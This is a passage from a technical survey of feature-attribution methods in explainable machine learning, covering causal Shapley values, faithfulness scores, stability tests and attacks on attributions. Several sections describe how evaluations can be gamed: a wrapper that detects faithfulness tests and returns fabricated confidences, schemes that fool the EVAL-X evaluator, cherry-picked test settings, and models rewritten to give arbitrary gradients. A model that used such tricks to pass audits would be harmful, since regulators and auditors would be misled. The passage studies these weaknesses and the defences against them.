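Here Y is the target, and do(S) means that someone sets the features in S by hand, overriding their usual causes. The method then averages over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the glucose level by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so it can't create an association between them.

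Consider a patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrates and has a glucose level of 145. Given the glucose level alone, the probability of diabetes is 81 percent. Given both values, it is 15 percent, the same as the average. The attributions are:

| Feature | Ordinary Shapley value | cc-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Carbohydrates | −0.33 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 0.33 |

The cc-Shapley value of zero correctly indicates that breakfast is not a risk factor. But as Martin and Haufe acknowledge, the values no longer add up to the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average. A doctor who asks why a patient with such high glucose has only an average predicted risk needs to know about the breakfast, and cc-Shapley leaves it out.

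If two coin flips cause the target, setting a flip by hand has the same effect as observing it. When the target is the exclusive-or of the flips, cc-Shapley therefore agrees with ordinary Shapley values and gives each flip 0.25 if the target is 1 and −0.25 if it is 0. Martin and Haufe make this point with the product of two flips, which works only if the flips are coded as 1 and −1. Their paper codes them as 0 and 1, so each flip on its own is associated with the product.

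They prove that cc-Shapley gives a feature zero importance if the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, implies that the feature is independent of the target. They present this as the SAP, assuming that every connection in the graph shows up as an association in the data. Exclusive-or violates that assumption. There, cc-Shapley gives the flips importance, which the original SAP forbids but the graph-based condition allows, so the graph-based condition is the better criterion.

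The answer depends on the causal graph. Suppose the target is a secret bit, x₁ is a random key, and x₂ is the encrypted bit, which is 1 if exactly one of the other two is 1. The data have the same distribution as in the coin-flip example, but x₂ is now a collider, so cc-Shapley assigns 0 to the key and 0.25 or −0.25 to the encrypted bit. The two cases differ only in their causes, so no amount of data is enough to determine which attribution is right.

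Users therefore need to know the causal graph, and the method assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the others. Each feature must also keep the same meaning throughout the dataset, so ordinary pixels can't serve as features. The method also requires a lot of computation. In the dialysis study, which has 42 features, each feature has about 2.2 trillion possible contexts, and each context requires fitting two models.

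Martin and Haufe also tested cc-Shapley on measurements of eight proteins, using a published causal graph to explain the level of one of them, PKA. Ordinary Shapley values gave another protein, PKC, mixed or negative importance, while cc-Shapley kept the slightly positive relationship PKC has with PKA when analyzed alone. This result is suggestive, but agreement with a single-feature analysis is a poor test of a method intended to improve on such analyses.

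Other causal versions of the Shapley value give different answers in the breakfast example. Do-Shapley also intervenes on the feature under study, and it gives both features zero because neither causes diabetes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) explains the model's output instead of the disease, and its method gives carbohydrates a negative value. Even with a causal graph, then, one still has to decide whether to explain the disease or the output, and whether a symptom counts as important.

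### Pruning, auditing and finding causes

A developer who wants to prune inputs without retraining the model can safely drop any input that the model does not use, and marginal Shapley values give such an input zero. If the developer can retrain, the relevant test is the earlier one of dropping a feature and retraining on the rest. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the resulting rise in the lowest possible error the feature's conditional importance.

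By this standard, the developer should keep a useful suppressor and both flips in exclusive-or, but can drop citric acid from the wine data if the other features do replace it. Two identical features both score zero, so the developer should drop one and then recalculate the scores. The SAP is the wrong criterion for this purpose, since dropping the suppressor in the earlier example reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) similarly warns that selecting features by their individual association with the target tends to discard pairs that matter only jointly.

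In an audit of a hiring model, whether the model uses a protected attribute such as sex is a separate question from whether it treats equally able men and women equally. Suppose an aptitude test gives men five extra points for the same ability, and the model subtracts five points from men's scores. Marginal Shapley values show that the model uses sex, which is the relevant evidence if a rule forbids any such use. But the model uses sex to correct the test's bias, and deleting the attribute would bring the bias back.

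A model can also depend on an attribute that isn't among its inputs. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional Shapley values still assigned importance to body mass index, which the model never received, because it is correlated with the inputs. An auditor could use this to look for stand-ins for a protected attribute, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can do this too. The SAP doesn't help the auditor here, because it compares sex with actual job performance, not with the model's decisions.

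Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, recommend using a fairness measure to assess whether a model is fair. If it isn't, an attribution may help explain why. This advice seems right, since an attribution of zero for sex doesn't show that a model treats men and women equally.

Someone looking for the causes of a disease needs to know what would happen to the disease if a feature changed. The SAP can rule out suppressors but not glucose, even though lowering a patient's glucose before the test doesn't cure diabetes. cc-Shapley also gives glucose importance, because it is designed to recognise signs of the target as well as causes. A method like do-Shapley estimates the effect of changing a feature, but it requires a causal graph or an experiment. The leukaemia simulation avoided this difficulty because the genes determined the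 response by construction. In a real patient, the disease may also change gene activity.

### Proposals for the field

Haufe and colleagues blame the confusion on researchers who design an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. They propose this order of work:

1. Find out what information the users need.
2. Turn those needs into formal problems and requirements.
3. Design methods that solve these problems.
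4. Analyse in theory whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test them on data with known answers.
6. Improve secondary qualities, such as robustness.

They acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that step 2 has captured what users want, so they suggest that people from different disciplines and professions seek agreement on it. Such work can also show that a problem is harder than it looked. For example, they cite a proof that recommending the smallest real-world change that would reverse a decision generally requires complete knowledge of the causal model.

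Bordt and colleagues compare attributions to summary statistics, since SHAP reduces a function to a list of numbers much as the mean reduces a distribution to one number. A statistic has an interpretation if it expresses an intuitive idea and is clearly connected to that idea. By this standard, a counterfactual explanation has an interpretation, because it shows which change to the input would alter the prediction. They argue that most feature attributions have none. The methods are all presented as showing which features are important, but their results disagree, so they can't all be expressing the same idea.

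Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, support a similar complaint with a survey of 617 papers from leading machine-learning conferences. They used a language model to classify what each paper claimed. About 77 percent proposed a new method and 56 percent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11 percent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44 percent did not know how to check an explanation's quality. *Position* proposes a checklist with five items: a clear definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete application, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting.

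All three groups want researchers to state the question before offering a method, much as Shanklin and colleagues ask testers to justify each choice behind a faithfulness score. They disagree about faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider it necessary in most cases but rarely sufficient, while Haufe and colleagues consider the SAP necessary for the common purposes. If faithfulness means showing every input that affects the output, one list of scores can't satisfy both criteria for a suppressor. The sensible solution is to report two clearly labeled lists, one about the model and one about the target.

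They also disagree about testing. Haufe and colleagues rely on artificial data, where the right answer is known, and distrust human judgment. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider it a pitfall to rely only on "synthetic metrics" and want studies of whether explanations help people with real tasks. Such studies can show that an explanation is useful, but Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed that a useful explanation can be incorrect.

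Bordt and colleagues doubt that benchmarks can show what an attribution means, and they point out that a contest between the mean and the median would be absurd. This is a good objection to ranking attribution methods that answer different questions, but not to testing a method on the question it claims to answer. Statisticians routinely use simulated data to check whether a procedure recovers a known quantity.

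## Optimising and inflating faithfulness scores

A computer can calculate a faithfulness score for any attribution, so it can also search for the attribution with the highest score. Every faithfulness score therefore defines an attribution method. Some papers propose a method on other grounds and then report that it scores well. If the score measures quality, it is unclear why anyone should use such a method instead of maximising the score directly.

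Zhou and Shah raised this question about models that classify text. In their terms, an attribution e* solves a score m for an input x if no other attribution scores higher:

m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every attribution e

### Two scores that occlusion maximises

Zhou and Shah proved that occlusion achieves the best possible result on two published scores without any search. For text, occlusion deletes each word in turn and uses the drop in the model's confidence as that word's attribution. The first score is the rank correlation between the attributions and the drops from deleting single words. Occlusion's attributions are those drops, so its correlation is always 1. The second score records whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. Occlusion's top-ranked word is the one whose deletion lowers the model's confidence most, so if deleting any single word changes the class,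 deleting the top-ranked word also changes it.

The argument about the predicted class strictly holds only for two classes. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Deleting one word might give 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Deleting another might give 0.45, 0.55 and 0, which changes the prediction even though the original class's probability falls by less.

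Any attribution method can also serve as a score. For example, if a tester graded attributions by how close they come to LIME's, LIME would always score highest, but nobody would accept this as evidence for LIME. Treating a top comprehensiveness score as evidence for a method is circular in the same way if the method was designed to maximise comprehensiveness.

### Searching for the best ranking

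Optimising comprehensiveness and sufficiency requires a search over word rankings. Zhou and Shah used versions of these metrics that delete or restore words one at a time in ranked order and average the results over all steps. They searched for the ranking that maximises comprehensiveness (higher is better) minus sufficiency (lower is better).

Their sentences had 19 words on average, which allows about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ rankings, far too many to try. However, each step of the calculation depends only on the words ranked so far, so a half-finished ranking already has a partial score. This makes a beam search possible:

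1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Extend every ranking kept so far by each word it doesn't yet contain.
3. Calculate the partial scores and keep the best 100 rankings.
4. Repeat until the rankings contain every word, then take the best one.
5. Turn the ranks into attributions and shift them all by the same amount, so that words that count against the prediction get negative values as far as possible.

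The search examines about 15,700 partial rankings for a 19-word sentence. On a sentiment model for movie reviews, it achieved a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best existing method, and 0.218 for a random ranking. Its sufficiency was 0.020, compared with 0.033 for LIME. Even a search that kept only one ranking at each step reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717 and took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME. Zhou and Shah conclude that people who accept these two scores as measures of quality have no reason not to use the search.

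However, several attributions may tie for the best score. In the earlier A-B-C example, where A and B are redundant, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 0.3 if C ranks between A and B, and both 0.375 otherwise. Their difference is zero for all six rankings, so the search would return whichever ranking it tried first.

### Whether the search finds planted words

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and concluded that there was little cause for concern.

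Zhou and Shah began with four other faithfulness scores. The search came first on the share of words that must be deleted to change the predicted class, with 25.2 percent against 28.1 for LIME. It was roughly level with LIME on the test that deletes only the top word, and behind it on the rank correlation for single deletions. The remaining score measures whether the model's confidence rises steadily as words are restored from least to most important. A random ranking came first on that score, which Zhou and Shah consider flawed.

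They also checked whether the search was exploiting quirks of the model, such as a word that matters only after one particular set of other words has been deleted. If so, slightly shuffling the ranking should ruin its scores. When they added random noise to the ranks, the search lost its advantage a little faster than other methods on some scores, but it still had the best comprehensiveness after heavy shuffling.

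In their most informative check, they assigned new labels to the reviews at random, so that the original words no longer predicted the label, and then planted text that revealed it. New models trained on this data could do well only by using the planted text. This text was a short addition such as "terrible" or "excellent", a whole sentence, or a set of replacements, such as changing "a", "an" and "the" all to "the" in one class. In some versions, they altered only one of the two classes.

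The table shows the share of planted words each method found when it could name as many words as were planted. The comprehensiveness figures come from the ordinary sentiment model.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Short, both classes | Short, one class | Sentence, both classes | Sentence, one class | Replacement, both classes | Replacement, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
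| LIME | 0.682 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The search did better than LIME at finding the planted words once, worse twice and equally well three times. Zhou and Shah are right to call the search's results competitive, but its higher comprehensiveness brought no clear gain in finding those words. The gradient method had less than half the search's comprehensiveness, yet it found slightly more of the planted sentences when both classes contained one.

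The search clearly won in only one setting, where just one class contained planted sentences. Deleting the planted sentence there turns the review into a typical member of the other class, so an explanation that selects exactly those words scores high on comprehensiveness. When both classes contain a planted sentence, deleting it produces a review that belongs to neither class.

Zhou and Shah point out that nobody can solve a test with planted answers in the way they solved comprehensiveness, because the planted words are hidden from the attribution method. Accuracy is likewise informative because the tester compares a model's predictions with labels that the model can't see. A faithfulness score such as comprehensiveness uses no hidden information, so an attribution method can calculate anything that the tester can.

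### Training an explainer on the scores

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, optimised ten faithfulness scores at once by training a neural network to produce attributions. They did this in stages:

1. Run existing attribution methods on many inputs. For images they used 14 methods.
2. Discard near-duplicates, then discard any attribution that falls below a threshold on any of the ten scores.
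3. Train the network to imitate the attributions that remain.
4. Gradually change the training goal, so that the network learns to make its attributions correlate with the effects of removing features.

They then judged the network by the same ten scores. It had the best or joint best average rank on all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On retinal scans, for example, its deletion area (lower is better) was 0.463 when it only imitated other methods and 0.356 with both training goals. This shows that the optimisation worked, but a network trained on a score should do well on that score.

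Some of its competitors were also weak. LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs, each ran on just ten altered copies of an input. Ten results can't determine a linear formula with more than ten coefficients, and a formula covering every patch of a photograph has many more.

Guo and colleagues describe the attribution that maximises the scores as "a ground truth from a theoretical perspective". They prove that an attribution is optimal on all ten scores if its totals correlate as well as possible with the effects of removal for every choice of feature sets. But the proof starts by supposing that such an attribution exists. It does exist for a model that simply adds up positive contributions. In the A-B-C example it does not:

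- Removing C lowers the output by 0.3 and removing B lowers it by 0, so C needs a higher attribution than B.
- Removing A and B lowers the output by 0.6 and removing A and C lowers it by 0.3, so B needs a higher attribution than C.

Even if one attribution maximised every score, it would not be an independently known ground truth, because its definition depends on the scores it is supposed to validate.

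Once trained, the network produces attributions without running the model it explains. This makes it fast, but if a hospital updated its risk model, the attributions would still describe the old model until someone retrained the network.

### Combining attributions

A less drastic approach is to combine attributions from existing methods. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) takes a weighted average of several attributions for the same prediction, using non-negative weights ω₁, …, ω_k that add up to 1. A standard optimisation program finds the weights that minimise infidelity, sensitivity to small changes in the input, or the sum of the two.

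The combination has a mathematical guarantee. If Q is the infidelity and eᵢ is the attribution from method i, then

Q(combination) = Σ ωᵢQ(eᵢ) − disagreement

where the disagreement term measures how much the methods' predictions about removals differ, and is never negative. The reason is that errors can cancel. If one attribution predicts a fall 0.2 too large and another predicts a fall 0.2 too small, their average is exactly right.

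Decker and colleagues chose the weights using 50 random changes to each image and tested them using 200 new changes. For one network, the combination's infidelity was 2.595, compared with 2.916 for the best single method. But the gain didn't fully carry over to ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps with blended neighbouring pixels, where lower scores are better. When they removed the top 10 percent of pixels, the combination optimised for infidelity scored −2.66, worse than guided backpropagation alone at −3.09. The combination optimised for stability scored best, at −3.36.

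The guarantee covers only the score. In the earlier example of a 70-year-old patient, the gradient for age was 0.02 and integrated gradients gave 1.4. Their average, 0.71, is neither the effect of one more year nor the effect of being 70 rather than newborn. Decker and colleagues rescale all attributions to lie between 0 and 1 before combining them, but the rescaled values still measure different things. Rescaling also removes negative values, so the result can't show that a patient's low C-reactive protein reduced the predicted risk.

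They acknowledge that a weakness shared by all the methods can carry over to the combination. The suppressor example shows that optimisation can also discard the only method without the weakness. In that example, an attribution that gave the suppressor x₂ a score of zero had a higher infidelity than occlusion when a tester removed x₂. If the two attributions agree about x₁ and the tester removes one feature at a time, the combination with the lowest infidelity therefore gives no weight to the attribution that scored x₂ zero. More data or a better optimiser would only make this outcome more certain.

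Whether an optimised attribution ranks a suppressor highly depends on the score its designer chose. In the earlier example with a weak predictor x₃, one ranking put the suppressor x₂ second and another put it last. Measured by accuracy after the second step, insertion minus deletion is 96.9 − 61.8 = 35.1 points with x₂ second and 87.3 − 50 = 37.3 points with it last. Of these two rankings, a search for the largest difference would select the one with x₂ last, while a search on insertion alone would select the one with x₂ second.

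### A wrapper that inflates comprehensiveness

All of these methods improve the score by changing the attribution. Hsia and colleagues instead kept the highlighted words the same and changed the model. They relied on the out-of-distribution problem. Highlighted words on their own, or a text without them, look quite unlike a natural document, so a program can detect when someone is running a faithfulness test.

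They trained a detector to tell apart natural texts, highlights for each class, and texts that had lost their highlight for each class. Then they wrapped the original model in a program that does the following:

- For a natural text, it returns the original model's output.
- For a highlight that supports class y, it returns a confidence of 1 in y.
- For a text without its highlight for class y, it returns a confidence of 0 in y.

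On movie reviews, the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, stayed at 92.4. The highlights were the top 10 percent of words, and comprehensiveness changed as follows:

| Highlights | Original model | Wrapped model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlights on the wrapped model therefore scored far better than LIME did on the original one. A perfect detector would have raised the scores further, but this one was right only 85 to 94 percent of the time on these reviews.

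The wrapper can raise the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency to at most 1, because if the model's confidence in the full text is c, comprehensiveness can't exceed c and sufficiency can't fall below c − 1. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the wrapper raised LIME's difference from 0.16 to 1.00. On movie reviews, most of the gain was in comprehensiveness, because the original model was already 85.8 percent confident when given only the highlights.

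The wrapped model does lose confidence when the highlighted words are removed, so comprehensiveness describes it correctly. But the two models give the same outputs on natural reviews. The difference between 0.18 and 0.89 comes entirely from texts nobody would write, so users can't use it to decide which highlight better explains a prediction about a real review.

### Highlights that encode the label

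Some attribution methods train two networks together, a selector that picks a few features and a predictor that tries to infer the label from them. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that the predictor can be accurate even when the selected features are a poor explanation of the label. With one such method, L2X, the predictor correctly classified 96.0 percent of handwritten digits from a single selected pixel per image.

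No single pixel contains that much information. The selector had itself recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, for example using one position for every 3 and another for every 8. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best strategy under a penalty on the number selected is to select at most one feature. Retraining doesn't reveal the encoding, because a retrained network can learn it too. Rong and colleagues found the same leak in the shapes of masks.

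Jethani and colleagues therefore proposed EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on inputs where each feature has a 50 percent chance of being hidden. Because the features are hidden at random, the evaluator can't learn a code. The evaluator then predicts the label from each highlight, and a sharp drop in accuracy is a sign of encoding. *Don't be fooled* (2023) also favours this kind of evaluator over retraining, partly because one evaluator can test every attribution method.

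Hsia and colleagues inflated EVAL-X scores on movie reviews with two simple schemes that use only the model's predicted class, not how the model reached it.

One scheme counted how often each word appeared in positive and negative training reviews, then highlighted the words in a review that most strongly favoured the predicted class. The evaluator's accuracy was 61.5 percent with one highlighted word, 83.7 percent with ten and 92.4 percent with 100, compared with 92.5 percent for the original model. Only a drop in accuracy of at least 10 percent counted as detection, so ten words were enough to avoid detection.

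The other scheme runs the evaluator on the words of the review one by one until the evaluator outputs the predicted class, then highlights that word. With full access to the evaluator, its output matches the predicted class exactly. Without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four models to imitate the evaluator, combined their votes, and passed the test with highlights of 50 words or more.

The word-counting scheme finds words associated with the label, so its highlights may reasonably describe the data. They do not explain the model's prediction, because two models that reach the same prediction for entirely different reasons would get the same highlights and therefore the same score.

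### Detecting encoded labels

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave the first general definition of this kind of cheating. A highlight encodes the label if the choice of features provides information about the label beyond the values of those features:

P(label | highlighted values, this choice of features) ≠ P(label | highlighted values)

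One of their examples has two coin flips and a switch, all independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label copies the first flip 90 percent of the time if the switch is 1, and the second flip 90 percent of the time if it is 0. An explanation that highlights only the relevant flip never shows the switch, but which flip it highlights reveals the switch's position. If the first flip is 1, the label has a 70 percent chance of being 1. If the explanation also highlights that flip, the chance is 90 percent.

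This could easily happen in medicine. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain who have a troponin blood test, which indicates whether the heart is injured. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts whether the patient will die, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that highlights the scan or the X-ray but never troponin does not show why that image mattered.

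ROAR gives the incomplete explanation in the coin example a perfect score. Once the relevant flip is removed, the other flip and the switch carry no information about the label, so a retrained model can only guess. EVAL-X does better if it uses the log-likelihood, which accounts for the evaluator's confidence. Puli and colleagues proved that the explanation with the best possible log-likelihood never encodes the label. However, when neither explanation is optimal, as is often the case if explanations have to be short, one that encodes the label can still score higher than one that doesn't.

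Their own score, STRIPE-X, adds a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × encoded information

The encoded information is the mutual information between the label and the choice of features, given the highlighted values. They set α to 20 in their experiments. With a perfect evaluator, the coin example gives:

| Highlighted features | Evaluator's accuracy | EVAL-X (log-likelihood) | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
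| Switch and relevant flip | 90% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Relevant flip only | 90% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always the first flip | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always the switch | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The accuracy column helps to reconcile the proof about EVAL-X with the attacks by Hsia and colleagues, who measured accuracy and a related ranking metric. The explanation that hides the switch ties with the complete one on accuracy, which doesn't reflect that the evaluator gives its answers a probability of only 70 percent. The proof also assumes that the evaluator outputs the true probabilities, whereas the scheme that queries the evaluator searches for words on which a real evaluator is wrong.

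Puli and colleagues found encoding in methods that nobody had designed to encode. They made images in which a patch of colour determined which of two animal photographs set the label. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues had introduced to avoid encoding, had to choose one patch per image. It always chose the photograph that set the label, leaving out the colour that determined which photograph was relevant.

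They also asked the language model Llama 3 to judge short reviews that described a day and a movie with one adjective each. A second sentence either kept the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. The prompt asked for all the words the choice depended on. In more than 70 percent of cases, the model highlighted the adjective for the movie but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below −0.69, the lowest possible score for an explanation without encoding in this task.

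STRIPE-X is an improvement, but its penalty shrinks as the amount of encoded information falls, so a fixed α can miss an explanation that encodes only a little. The score also depends on learned estimates, and someone who could query them might search for their errors, as Hsia and colleagues did with EVAL-X. The definition of encoding is sounder because it states exactly what a highlight must conceal to count as misleading.

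### Choosing favourable settings

A researcher can also change the outcome without touching the attributions or the model. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three methods on handwritten digits by a deletion test in which lower scores are better. Changing the replacement for removed pixels from random noise to a blur moved layer-wise relevance propagation from last place to first:

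| Method | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Blücher and colleagues had shown that the choice of replacement for removed features can reverse a ranking. Wickstrøm and colleagues treated this choice as one a dishonest researcher could optimise. They combined three common replacements, three sizes of removal step, and the option to rescale the attributions, which gave 18 combinations. All have precedents in published work, so a reviewer would have little reason to object to any one. They then searched for the combination that gave a chosen method the largest advantage over the other two.

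On a set of small chest X-rays, the choice of settings could put any of the three methods first. On ImageNet, the gradient method came first whichever method the settings were chosen to favour, but one choice reduced its lead over Kernel SHAP from 3.79 points to 0.45, which could make a clear result look like a tie.

The proposed remedy, the mean resilience rank, averages each method's rank over every combination of settings. With three methods, one that always ranks first scores 0, one that always ranks last scores 0.67, and the average across the three is always 0.33. Across all four datasets, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. The first two are too close to separate, given how much their ranks varied between settings.

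This remedy makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that it takes much more computation and that someone still has to choose the list of settings. The ranks also depend on which methods are compared. More fundamentally, an average makes sense only if all the settings are meant to measure the same thing. In the A-B-C example, removing features one at a time and removing them in pairs led to opposite conclusions about the same attribution. An average over the two would be harder to manipulate than either, but it would not measure the effect of removing single features or of removing pairs.

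### Different threats and different defences

*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) lists both adjusting a test's settings and optimising explanations for a particular score as examples of manipulation. It is better to treat them separately, because they require control over different things and call for different defences.

A researcher who tests attribution methods on a public model can't use the wrapper without publishing a different model, so the attack casts little doubt on most published comparisons. It matters much more when a company supplies both a model and evidence that its explanations are faithful. A lender could present a high comprehensiveness score to a regulator, and the regulator would need access to the model's code or training process to rule out a wrapper. Attacks that change the attribution itself, such as those that hide a model's use of a protected attribute,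 pose a similar problem.

Inflating a score by choosing the settings requires no special access and can happen without any intent to deceive. A researcher might try several replacements for the removed features and report the one whose curves look most sensible. The natural defence is to fix the settings before seeing the results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial's outcomes in advance, and to report the results under alternative settings as well.

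Neither defence helps against an attribution optimised honestly for a fixed model with fixed settings, because its high score is genuine. Zhou and Shah disagree with Hsia and colleagues about how much Goodhart's law threatens comprehensiveness, partly because they examined different cases. Zhou and Shah's beam search found plausible rankings without changing the model, while Hsia and colleagues' wrapper changed the model and made random words look faithful.

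Hsia and colleagues consider it legitimate to optimise a benchmark, since "inspiring such efforts is the very purpose of a benchmark", but they ask whether these efforts lead to real progress. For comprehensiveness, the best evidence here is the experiment with planted words, because the search had no access to the answers. The search achieved higher comprehensiveness than LIME but was no better overall at finding the words that the models had to use.

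## Stability, robustness and randomisation tests

Researchers also commonly use two tests that don't involve removing features. In a stability test, they change the input slightly and favour methods whose attributions hardly change. They want attributions to change a lot in a randomisation test, where they scramble the model's weights.

### Measuring stability

Yeh and colleagues paired infidelity with a stability measure called max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution that a small change to the input can cause:

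Max-sensitivity = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over all inputs x′ within distance r of x

Here e(x) is the list of attributions for x, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, also divide by the size of the change to the input:

Local Lipschitz measure = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over the same inputs

Lower values mean more stability on both measures. Testers can't try every nearby input, so they estimate the maximum. Yeh and colleagues drew nearby inputs at random and kept the largest change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimiser that chose each new input based on the results so far. They allowed it 200 attributions per case, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Either search can miss the worst input and make a method look more stable than it is. For categorical data, where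 a tiny change has no meaning, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared real cases that lie close together.

Both measures also depend on the scale of the attributions and on whether they are rates or totals. Halving every attribution halves both measures without changing the ranking of the features. In the two-feature suppressor example, where the model's weights are 0.70 and −0.71, the gradient is the same for every input, so its local Lipschitz measure is 0. Integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's value, so its measure is 0.71. Both methods are exact here, and their measures differ only because the gradient is a rate of change while integrated gradients gives each feature's total contribution.

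### Stable attributions can be wrong

Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant attribution has the best possible max-sensitivity. The gradient in the suppressor example is just as stable. It describes the model, but it gives the larger weight to the suppressor.

Decker and colleagues measured the stability of seven attribution methods on several image networks. Guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient back through the network but sets negative values to zero, was the most stable on three of the four networks where they tested it. On one of them its max-sensitivity (lower is more stable) was 0.65, against 1.07 for integrated gradients and 1.21 for the gradient. Yet guided backpropagation is also the best-known failure on the randomisation test, because its maps hardly changed when the testers scrambled the model. It may be stable partly because its maps depend much more on the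 image than on the model.

### Unstable attributions can be right

A model's behaviour can differ sharply between two nearly identical inputs. Take the earlier model that returns the smaller of two numbers:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.01) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1.01, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

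The gradient changes completely although the output stays the same. Both gradients are correct, because a tiny change to the larger number doesn't affect the output. The gradients are 1.41 apart and the inputs are 0.014 apart, a ratio of 100. Moving the inputs closer together raises this ratio without limit, while max-sensitivity stays at 1.41. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity for this reason, since many neural networks have similar sudden changes of slope.

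The instability is still useful information. At (1, 1.01), the gradient implies that the second number doesn't matter, but lowering it by 0.5 lowers the output by 0.49. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that if an attribution varies much more than the model does around some input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. An unstable attribution may therefore be exact for one patient and misleading for a very similar one. Subhash and colleagues note that people often assume an explanation carries over to similar inputs.

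Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found this kind of instability in ordinary models. They altered a photograph of a bullmastiff so slightly that the predicted probability of the correct breed moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient map looked very different. On handwritten digits, small amounts of noise changed the maps from every method, and LIME's most of all. They conclude that whether an attribution should be stable when the model is not depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic dependence on background noise, but someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the features that the model uses consistently, which may require an attribution even more stable than the model.

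Instability is plainly an error of the attribution method when its results change but the input and model do not. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) ran LIME twice on the same photograph and got two different maps, because LIME samples altered copies at random. Rerunning a method with a new random seed is an easy way to check for this error. Random sampling may also explain some of LIME's apparent sensitivity to small input changes.

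### Attacks on attributions

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to a photograph that would alter its attribution map as much as possible. They repeatedly adjusted all the pixels in the direction that most altered the attribution, while limiting how far any pixel could change. Of the versions produced over 300 steps, they kept the one with the most altered attribution that the network still put in the original class. One attack lowered the importance of the top-ranked pixels, another moved the centre of the highlighted area, and a third raised the importance of a region the attacker chose. They showed examples for the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT in which the picture looked unchanged to people but the map was very different. They worry about a doctor using such a map to decide where to take a biopsy.

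Their explanation is the same as in the example of the smaller number. A network divides its inputs into many regions with different slopes, and a small push can move an image from one region into another. The attack shows that a map computed at a single point is a poor basis for a biopsy if someone else can influence the image. It doesn't show that the gradient gives the wrong slope in either region. The attack holds only the predicted class fixed, so the model's confidence may change.

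Whoever controls the model can alter attributions for every input at once. Suppose, as before, that feature B is always a copy of feature A. A model that returns A and a model that returns A + 100 × (B − A) give the same output for every real input, because B − A is always zero, so no accuracy test on real data can distinguish them. But the gradient is (1, 0) for the first model and (−99, 100) for the second. Both gradients are correct, so an auditor who relies on them learns how the developer wrote the formula, which may have little to do with how the model treats people. Conditional Shapley values, which use only the outputs for realistic inputs, are the same for both models. Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented by 2026 that attackers can produce arbitrary attribution maps with negligible changes to the prediction.

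### Smoothing and its effect on faithfulness

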